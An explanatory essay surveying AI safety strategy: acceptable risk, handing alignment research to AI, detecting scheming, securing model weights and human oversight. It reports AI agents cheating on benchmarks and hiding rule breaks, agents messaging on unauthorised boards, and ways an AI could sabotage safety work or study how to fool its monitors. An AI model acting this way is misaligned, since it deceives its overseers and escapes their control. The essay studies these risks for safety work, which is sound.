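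Each probability must be conditional on what happened at the earlier stages, as in Carlsmith's calculation. For example, a world too divided to agree on a ban might also be bad at detecting dangerous AI.

The survival stories also explain why Hobbhahn's list is so short. He expected AI to match top researchers within a few years, which makes technical barriers unlikely, and he assumed that nobody would stop racing, which rules out a ban. That leaves harmless aims and reliable detection, and his condition about scheming requires one or the other when AI takes over much of the research.

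*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) argues that there are many ways to fail and that several things must all go right. The world needs a safe strategy for deploying advanced AI, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations involved must work well enough to manage it. If each had an independent 50% chance, all three would go right only 12.5% of the time. If instead any one of four independent developments were enough to save humanity, and each had a 50% chance, humanity would survive about 94% of the time.

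Both descriptions could fit the same world. Harmless aims would be enough to save humanity, but several things might have to go right before every powerful AI had them. Soares's requirements are unlikely to be independent, since a world competent enough to meet one would probably have a better chance of meeting the others. We can't tell how likely survival is just by counting the ways to survive or fail.

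A measure that makes one survival story more likely can make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Since no disaster happens, nobody bans further research. In 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They think more people should work on turning accidents and near misses into support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one may save lives and hardly affect the chance of a ban.

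Barak describes a similar conflict in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Restricting access to powerful AI makes some dangers less likely but can concentrate power. Distributing AI widely can spread power but makes those dangers more likely. He expects neither extreme to work well. A restriction that seems essential to someone worried about theft may therefore seem dangerous to someone worried about dictatorship.

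### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, doubts that avoiding catastrophe requires any particular list of measures. He thinks humanity has a fair chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the groups working specifically on the problem hardly grow, whereas a company won't get started unless its founder does several particular things. He prefers to think of a playbook of measures, each of which helps a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes very well, even if people neglect the others.

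Karnofsky's playbook includes alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Even a loose voluntary standard might make it embarrassing for a company to ignore safety, and governments might later turn it into law. A cheap alignment method that worked for AI of any strength could achieve most of what is needed on its own. He was less hopeful that information security could, even if it were very successful. The proposal for a careful AI company is controversial, and Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder.

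He thinks humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, he imagines companies that fix every problem they notice. Incidents become rarer, but the AI has only learned not to get caught, as Cotra feared, and misaligned AI ends up running the world.

MacAskill's view is similar to Karnofsky's. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he suggests a takeover risk between 1% and 40% and recommends "everything and the kitchen sink", including many easy measures that each help a bit. Another commenter replied that the easy measures wouldn't get the risk below 50%, let alone down to "a comfortable 0.1%". *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a modest measure is worth pursuing only if it improves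 the odds enough to justify what people give up for it.

This disagreement is partly about how measures combine. Suppose the risk starts at 30% and each measure removes a fifth of whatever remains. One measure lowers it to 24%, and five lower it to just under 10%. Each is worth having even if the rest fail. Suppose instead that survival requires five things to go right, each with an independent 50% chance. The chance of survival is then about 3%, and raising one of the five to 60% brings it only to 3.75%. In that case, a little progress on one problem achieves almost nothing until people make progress on the others.

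A playbook can still imply a minimum requirement. In the example that starts at 30%, anyone who won't accept a risk above 10% needs at least five measures, although any five will do. Karnofsky may be right that no particular measure is indispensable, but only a few of them could be far from enough.

### How much risk is acceptable

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk managers in other industries usually start by setting criteria for how much risk is acceptable, then reduce the risk until it meets them. AI developers instead mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A threshold determines when a company should act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

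*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states in numbers how likely and how severe a harm the company would tolerate. OpenAI's "critical" threshold, for instance, covers abilities that create a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat, but gives no probability.

Governments have been vague too. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI safety, and 16 developers signed commitments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces current efforts to define intolerable risks back to these agreements. It argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", for the help AI might give to someone making a biological weapon, are too imprecise to enforce consistently. The treaties on chemical weapons and landmines don't need a numerical threshold because they ban the weapons outright. An outright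 ban is harder with AI because people want most of what it can do.

Even the 0.1% risk from the discussion of MacAskill's views is not obviously acceptable. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means about eight million expected deaths. Someone might still accept that risk, or even a much higher one, if the alternative were a reckless rival whose AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone, but might refuse it if the alternative were to wait safely for ten years. The companies taking the risk also stand to gain far more from it than most of the people they endanger.

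A limit must specify which outcome it covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity then never recovers. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from it, the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is 1%. A company could meet a strict limit on catastrophes and still contribute to a gradual, permanent loss of human influence that involves no single disaster.

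Small risks also add up. If a company takes *n* independent steps, each with a risk *r* of catastrophe, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If ten steps each carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6%. If five companies each take ten such steps, it is about 39%. Keeping the total for ten steps below 1% would require a risk of about 0.1% per step. A limit that seems strict for one model may therefore be far too loose for an industry that releases several a year.

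Cappelen and colleagues use this to argue that detecting and disabling dangerous AI is unlikely to protect humanity for thousands of years. Human overseers make mistakes and off switches can fail, so every safeguard leaves some risk. Stronger AI might help people build better safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to outpace these safeguards from time to time, and enough of these dangerous periods would eventually lead to disaster.

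Their argument is weaker if the risks are connected. Suppose a company uses the same training method ten times, and there is a 1% chance that the method always produces a murderous AI and a 99% chance that it never does. The total risk is then 1%, rather than the 9.6% it would be if the ten risks were independent. The total can also stay low if the risk shrinks over time. If the first step has a risk of 1% and each later step has half the risk of the one before, even an endless series adds up to only about 2%. For the risk to shrink, each generation of AI would have to help make the next one safer, by more than enough to offset the next one's greater power.

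## AI systems that can be trusted with safety research

Many researchers are counting on each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. Under this plan, people wouldn't need to work out how to align a superintelligence themselves, which they may not manage in time. They would only have to make the first AI systems capable of safety research trustworthy. Those systems would work out how to align slightly stronger ones, which would then do the same for their successors.

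Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build this AI researcher, which would speed up the rest of the work. They might also manage to build it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided. Carlsmith accepts that both could be too hard. Even then, research done by AIs might produce evidence of the danger, which could help persuade people not to build superintelligence.

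*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the plan might proceed. Developers first confirm that an AI, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 and human researchers then study how to align Agent 1 and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the chance is low enough, Agent 1 joins the team that studies Agent 2. The AI systems do more of the work each time, until people let them run the further development and safeguarding of AI, a step called handoff. Carlsmith points out that AI could do expert-level alignment research well before handoff, with people still checking the results.

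### The bar for handoff

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's alignment roadmap gives the most detailed account of when to hand safety research over to AI systems, though they call it a very rough draft. It supplements *AI 2040*, a proposal from the nonprofit AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Greenblatt and Larsen are two of its six authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the proposal's treaty between the United States and China would allow a cautious decade for solving alignment. The roadmap also covers a world without such a treaty. It concentrates on Plan C, the middle of five levels of effort that Greenblatt labels A to E, in which a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals and is willing to slow down for several months.

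At first, the company makes its AI more capable and uses it for safety research, under safeguards that limit the harm an untrusted model could do. It continues until the AI reaches the minimum capability for handoff. AI at this level could do all the research needed to build better AI and keep it safe, if it were also aligned well enough and developers improved a few particular skills. The definition covers only general ability, so a thoroughly untrustworthy AI could meet it.

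At that point the company stops increasing its AI's general capability and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. It keeps some of the lead because the AI will need time to work carefully after the handoff.

Greenblatt and Larsen choose this moment because more capable AI is more useful for safety research. In one estimate, Greenblatt raises the speed-up in AI research labour to the power 0.6 to get the speed-up in safety research. Safety research would then go about 1.9 times as fast if AI research labour became three times as productive, and about five times as fast if it became fifteen times as productive. A company that paused earlier would use up its lead while it had less help from AI, but pausing later would require training AI that was harder to check and more likely to scheme.

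To be fit for handoff, the AI must also be "sufficiently aligned, wise, and competent" to make its successors better than itself in all these respects. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this happens the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose trustworthiness is scored from 0 to 100, the basin begins at 50, and each generation ends up 20% further from that edge than the one before. After ten generations, a series of AI systems that starts at 55 reaches about 81, while one that starts at 45 falls to about 19. Developers might have found the two starting points very hard to tell apart.

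Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he doesn't know exactly where it begins. His working target is AI that matches the best human safety experts in ability and judgement and works on the problem about as seriously as they do. He thinks judgement like Rohin Shah's or Nate Soares's would probably be good enough, even though the two hold very different views of the danger.

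He guesses that, given a good start and a lead of about a month, the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks. Small risks add up over several generations of AI, so each handover would need better odds than that.

### Bowman's earlier checklist

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published a checklist in 2024 that follows a similar path. It has three chapters: preparation, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", and life after AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the first, Anthropic stays close to the frontier so that its safety researchers can study the best models, and it aligns those models well enough to get useful research out of them. Bowman thought some misalignment would be tolerable at this stage because people would probably catch it before it caused a catastrophe.

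By the end of the second chapter, the company must have completely solved the core problems of alignment, or at least solved a problem nearly as hard, such as making AI reliably accept correction. Greenblatt and Larsen require less before people give up control, because they expect the AI to keep improving its own alignment afterwards.

Greenblatt criticised the checklist when it came out, saying that a perfect solution was unlikely and that Bowman had named no concrete research that might produce one. He also wanted a clearer plan for what would happen next, which Bowman had largely left to governments. Greenblatt preferred to build AI that people could safely defer to, and then have more than three years before anyone needed to build anything much smarter. The Plan C roadmap assumes a lead of a year at most, so it describes what he would do with too little time and falls far short of what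 he thinks would be safe.

A researcher writing on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025 also thought developers were unlikely to understand alignment adequately in time. Competition between companies meant developers couldn't count on being able to wait, but the researcher still expected them to muddle through.

### Honesty, obedience and judgement

Suppose a company asks its AI whether a new training method would be safe to use on a much stronger model. A scheming AI might know of a flaw and hide it. An AI that wasn't scheming might still follow instructions badly, perhaps by skipping half the experiments and writing a confident report anyway. A more obedient AI would run every experiment and report the results accurately, but could still misjudge what they implied for the stronger model. Avoiding that mistake takes good judgement, and people can't check the answer without building the stronger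 model.

Greenblatt expects companies to succeed in training AI to follow instructions on short tasks that are easy to check, because customers will pay for this. He is more worried about long, open-ended work on confusing questions. He wants any AI that takes over safety research to show good judgement in open-ended work, accept shutdown and modification through official channels, and leave decisions about humanity's long-term future to people.

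Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI without hidden aims could still lead a company to release a scheming model. In one of their examples, an AI doing safety research writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, so might not think to check for it.

Imagine that an honest AI researcher designs five tests for a new model. A model that isn't scheming always passes them, while a schemer passes each one 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise it as a test. The company begins with a 20% suspicion that the model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model passes all five. If the tests are independent, the odds of scheming become

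1/4 × 0.2^5 = 0.00008

which is a chance of about 0.008%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five tests contain the same clue, and that a schemer who sees the clue passes every time. A schemer's chance of passing all five is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^5 ≈ 0.1

and the chance that the model is scheming comes out at about 2.4%, or 300 times the first figure. The AI researcher reported every result truthfully. Its mistake was to treat the five results as separate pieces of evidence.

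Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI's mistakes will be harder to find. Developers train AI on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, and some of their arguments may become too complicated for anyone to follow.

Scientists usually correct their mistakes by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. Their mistake did little harm, but a company that trusted a mistaken safety assessment might release a misaligned AI before anyone found the error.

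### Can people grade the research?

The plan depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Carlsmith takes the difficulty of doing this seriously but thinks it varies with the type of research. Some projects try to improve a metric, such as how often a model lies. Others resemble ordinary science, in which researchers make predictions and test them. Conceptual work, which is more like philosophy, is the hardest to grade because people can do little except think about it and often fail to agree.

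AI is already good at improving the numbers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave ten known faults in small models, including deception and reward hacking, to teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score, then tried again. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

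(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

The researchers combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. A method that scored 0.9 on one benchmark and 0.1 on another would get 0.3 overall, compared with 0.5 with an ordinary average.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison was uneven because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. Giving the agents a human idea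 to start from didn't improve their results.

The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid that they had broken a rule. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the agents' code before each run. This kind of supervision takes few resources but could miss errors that both copies were prone to.

These results are good evidence that AI can do useful safety research on well-defined problems. A member of Apollo Research argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that automating such research should already be a priority. In these experiments, however, people chose the benchmarks in advance, so the agents didn't have to decide whether a benchmark measured the right thing, or whether a good score would mean anything for a much more capable model.

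Carlsmith proposes using AI for the research that people can grade, and directing much of that research at better ways of grading the rest. For example, researchers could train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still grade. This would give them some idea of how it would do on problems too hard for them to grade. They could also have AI systems debate each other's work in front of a human judge.

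People can also judge work by how it was produced. A reader who can't follow string theory may still trust a textbook because of its authors' reputation and the reviewers who checked it. Similarly, people might trust an AI's conceptual research if they had good evidence that the AI was honest and had done well on comparable problems. Bowkis and colleagues think this approach is among the most promising, but they point out that nobody yet knows how to predict whether good performance will carry over to questions whose answers people can't check. Until someone does, success like that of Chen and colleagues' agents supports giving AI more research to do, but not letting it judge whether its successors are safe.

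### The first critical try

MIRI's objection that alignment methods must work on the first critical try applies directly to handing safety research over to AI. If the AI that takes over is badly misaligned, people may not be able to stop it. Greenblatt accepts much of this. He writes that a company would need to establish that its AI behaves well on tasks that people couldn't have checked, in circumstances too dangerous to test even once.

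His plan does make the first try easier. AI at the level of top human experts is more like the models researchers already understand than a superintelligence would be. The company could also hand over one type of work at a time, while people kept making the decisions the AI handled badly. Further dangerous steps would follow as AI became stronger, but the AIs preparing for them might work more than thirty times as fast as human researchers.

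MIRI also doubts that this kind of research will be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in their book's online resources that proposed solutions to alignment tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of the book, quotes the passage.

Greenblatt thinks that ordinary machine learning research, without any deep new understanding, could greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover. In an online debate, he guessed that a very good effort of this kind might cut that risk from 50% to 5%. He assumed a huge amount of work, done very well and at the right time, by people who already had powerful AI to help them and to experiment on. He also said the total reduction in risk was unclear.

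His opponent in the debate answered that a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the methods would tend to work or fail together and mistakes in carrying them out would add to the risk. If all the methods failed together in a fifth of the cases where AI would otherwise take over, the risk could never fall below 10%, however many methods the company used. For the risk to fall to 5%, the methods could all fail together in no more than a tenth of those cases.

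Greenblatt's 5% is also not a forecast of what companies will achieve. He and Larsen write in the roadmap that the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI, because the company has so little time. They expect companies to do something much less sensible than Plan C.

### Handing over without deciding to

Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that companies will make a deliberate handoff at all. Managers may find handing over more frightening than building a stronger model, so they will put off the handoff and build the model. Eventually the research will move too fast for people to follow. AI will then be running it in practice, without the company having paused or checked that the AI was fit for the job.

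Keeping people in charge of approvals may not prevent this. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people learn to judge difficult work by doing it, so those who only review AI's work gradually lose the ability to judge it. Their reviews may still sound competent, and if the AI performs well, nothing will force them to notice the loss.

Greenblatt and Larsen recommend that companies measure how close their AI is to the minimum capability for handoff and make an open decision when it gets there. This is sensible, but the measurement would be difficult. Anthropic and METR had trouble establishing whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, a much simpler question than whether AI could take over the company's safety research.

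### What would show that an AI meets the bar

A company would need good evidence that its AI wasn't scheming before it could rely on tests of the AI's judgement, since a schemer would try to pass them too. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest studying models that researchers have caught scheming or have deliberately made to scheme. If a detection method reliably picks out these models, and developers understand why it works, they have some reason to trust it on a new model. But the artificial schemers might differ from real ones, so success on several kinds of schemer would be more convincing.

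The Redwood Research post also describes ways to test an AI's judgement:

- Researchers could keep a field's later discoveries out of the training data and see whether the AI makes them for itself. Experts could mark its work because they already know how the field developed.
- They could give it questions that human researchers have studied without publishing the results. MIRI has unpublished work on alignment that might serve this purpose.
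- They could deliberately supervise training less well and measure how much worse the AI then does on harder tasks. A small drop would suggest that its good behaviour doesn't depend on people being able to catch every mistake.

Long trials are feasible. If AI systems worked for five months after the handoff at fifty times human speed, they would do about 21 years of human work. A one-month trial at the same speed would cover about four years of human work. But people might need many months, or even years, to check four years of conceptual research.

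Greenblatt thinks these tests would give developers useful information, but he doesn't expect them to provide strong assurance. If a company had only a few months, he thinks the testing would probably be a mess. The company would then have to hand over to the AI systems once that seemed better than the alternatives, which he warns might still be extremely risky. Its best option could therefore exceed any reasonable limit on risk.

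An AI's written reasoning could give people a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its behaviour in tests, provided it can't plan sabotage without writing the plan down and people can read what it writes. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this the most promising principled way to rule out scheming. It becomes less reliable as models learn to do more of their thinking without writing it down. UK AISI found this happening in mathematics, though planning sabotage may be harder or easier than mathematics to do without writing.

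Developers would also have to avoid training the AI to hide its reasoning, as Google accidentally did when it penalised a model's written reasoning. Readable reasoning is less useful for catching honest mistakes. A reviewer might notice a sentence about deceiving the company, but could easily miss that the AI never checked whether its five tests shared a flaw.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't assume this evidence will be available. In the scenario they use to plan research, AI systems already do some of their reasoning in a form people can't read, and the tools for translating it work poorly. The company would then depend much more on its experiments with artificial schemers.

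## Secure model weights and human oversight of automated research

Monitoring, readable reasoning and experiments with artificial schemers cover only the copies of a model that the company runs itself. A thief could run the stolen weights without these safeguards, and could train the model a little further until it stopped refusing dangerous requests. This is why Hobbhahn made secure weights one of his two minimum requirements.

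A stolen model is also cheap to use, because the thief pays to run it but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate that running a model costs less than $5 per million tokens. The report counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A company whose weights are stolen may also lose its lead over rivals, and with it the chance to slow down and test its models.

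### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, and listed benchmark measures for each. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

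| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations, of which top states can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
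| 5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND says a level 4 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that a level 5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024, it judged that level 5 was not yet possible and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

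The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A company could therefore adopt every level 4 measure and still be unsure whether they would keep state hackers out.

The hardware limits at level 4 show why strong security interferes with business. A two-terabyte model could be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes, but over a connection limited to one gigabyte a day, it would take about five and a half years. At roughly four bytes per token, the same limit would let the model send out only 250 million tokens a day. That might be plenty for a model used inside the company, but far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits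 work and what they would cost.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of the requirements for level 5. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, and up to $1 billion to spend. Its main example of a target is an AI company that has almost fully automated its research. The company would keep its weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and only code it had tested and signed could run in the enclaves. AI systems would run their research experiments elsewhere in the network. The draft counts a misaligned AI as a kind of insider, but it doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at one.

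### Where the developers stand

The draft's lead author says AI companies don't publicly state their security levels, and estimated in the talk *Security* that most leading companies were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after an incident at Anthropic in April 2026, puts them at roughly level 3.

In that incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two of them. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, though it learned about it from an outsider's tip.

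Anthropic describes its security plans in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It hopes and expects its protections to stop most attempts to steal weights, but says it can't assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But by October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, mostly to learn how much this would reduce productivity. Little of that effort went into physical security. The company aims to strengthen many of its internal systems by July 2027.

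Anthropic also narrowed its own standard in May 2025. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them (Anthropic, 2026).

For AI that can automate research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt something like level 4. Anthropic won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, because it fears that if careful developers stopped to add protections, careless ones would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic presents these measures as what it would take to keep people safe, which implies that anything less is not enough.

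Anthropic has a point, because a thief needs only one company's model. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and the chance of theft is 5% at two of them and 50% at the third. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 55%. Cutting the risk at one of the first two companies to 1% lowers the total only to 53%, while cutting the risk at the third to 5% lowers it to 14%. But this is a poor excuse for weak security at a company whose model is well ahead of the others, since that is the one a thief would want.

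### The bare-minimum recommendations

Secure weights don't stop an AI from doing harm inside the company that owns it. In 2024 a group of scientists from China and the West proposed as a red line that no AI should improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and help. They left open what meaningful approval would involve. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025), written after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, tries to fill this gap. Clymer, Duan and their colleagues come from Western organisations such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, and Chinese ones including Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and Tsinghua University.

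They recommend four safeguards, each meant to be in place before AI reaches a certain threshold:

| Before AI can | Developers should | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automate most internal research | Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test AI | AI sabotages safety work |
| Automate most internal research | Be able to detect AI grossly misusing computing power | AI secretly does dangerous work on the company's own machines |
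| Rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks | Governments and safety measures fall behind |
| Rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | Stop people and AI systems from stealing critical AI software | Stolen or escaped AI keeps improving elsewhere |

An AI could sabotage its assigned work by hiding dangerous aims in the training data it generates, falsifying the results of safety experiments, or failing to report what it sees when monitoring other systems. It could also secretly misuse computing power. For example, an agent given computers for one experiment might use them to study how to fool its monitors, or it might infect the company's servers so that staff no longer know what is running on them.

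The participants agreed on these points only in general terms, and the recommendations are not binding. Still, the agreement between Chinese and Western researchers to include protection against theft is significant, because companies on each side worry about the other side's spies.

### Whether AI has passed the thresholds

Clymer and colleagues define AI as having automated most internal research once a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

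If AI makes each researcher *m* times as productive, a company that gave it up would lose a share 1 − 1/*m* of its effective labour. It would lose about half by laying off half its staff, so it has passed the threshold if *m* is greater than 2. Cotra estimated, based on METR's assessment, that *m* was at least 4 for Anthropic, which would mean a loss of at least 75%. If that estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic has passed the threshold.

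Anthropic's own figures show how quickly this happened. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* in June 2026. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's report on the company's October securities filing, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude has also become better at deciding what to do next. At difficult points in real research sessions, it matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

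But writing code is only part of research. Kwa, a researcher at METR giving a personal view, explains why a large rise in code needn't mean an equally large rise in research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on other work that every piece of code requires and AI can't speed up. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, they could produce at most twice as much code. For code to rise 45-fold, that other work could have taken only about 2% of their time. More likely, engineers now produce a lot of code that wouldn't have been worth writing before.

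In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. So AI doesn't yet lead most of the company's research, though Anthropic probably depends on it enough to meet the workshop's definition.

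The threshold for rapid improvement is higher. AI would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Few thieves could get that much computing power, so AI might cross the threshold while only a government or a large company could make use of it.

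METR found that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training, so AI probably hasn't reached this threshold. Clymer and colleagues don't give a specific way to measure it, and they think AI may never reach it. But Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

### Understanding and monitoring

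Human understanding is already incomplete. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Nothing suggests that an AI caused the gap or tried to hide it. A company that can miss an ordinary fault for that long would probably find deliberate sabotage even harder to notice.

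Clymer and colleagues also say that developers shouldn't rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. Anthropic checked samples of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, looking for problems that Claude could detect. Anthropic's *Previous goals* reports that the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running them routinely. This is mildly reassuring, but it offers little evidence about problems that Claude might have overlooked or chosen not to report.

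Detecting misuse of computing power has gone worse. At OpenAI, agents left one another messages on unauthorised boards from May, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI either didn't notice what the agents were doing or didn't act effectively. It clearly lacked the ability the workshop recommended, at least for those training runs.

Anthropic is working towards what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027. In that state, the company would keep complete central records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Whether this meets the recommendation will depend on people being able to trust the AI doing the searching, or to catch it if it lied.

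Outside evaluators can check some of this, and their access has improved. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also saw an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, and later that year its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to its models and internal information.

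The public sees much less than the evaluators do, as the redactions in METR's assessment showed. In a review published in October 2026, METR also wrote that examples left out of the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could disclose that conclusion, but readers cannot check how much weaker the monitoring was, and Anthropic decides what METR may see.

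### Telling governments in time

When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release. Nobody in government could track which models companies were using internally, although AI would do its research there. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that it had developed, but not released, a model more capable than Mythos 5.

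That news came in a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. At the recent pace, models' time horizons more than triple in six months. A government relying on these reports could therefore be thinking about models with a third of the time horizon of those Anthropic was already using.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a better reporting system. It is meant for a project run by the US government, but private companies could use much of it. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power and efficiency, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. They would have to report an ability well before it was dangerous enough to halt the project. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to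 send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

A fast warning is of little use if the government takes months to respond. Clymer and colleagues accept this and say governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the American government to be able to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks, but notes that Congress can take several years to act. That power also wouldn't stop a company from using a dangerous model for its own research. Disclosure could still help before new laws arrive, since officials who knew which model was most dangerous could help protect it from foreign spies.

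### Power and secrecy

Some people worry that securing the weights would give a few people too much power. Whoever controls the only copies of the best AI has an advantage over everyone else, and the strongest protection would probably involve the government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government can provide the secure sites and counterintelligence that level 5 requires. It adds that companies have too little reason to pay for this, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. But a government that guarded the weights would also be well placed to take control of them.

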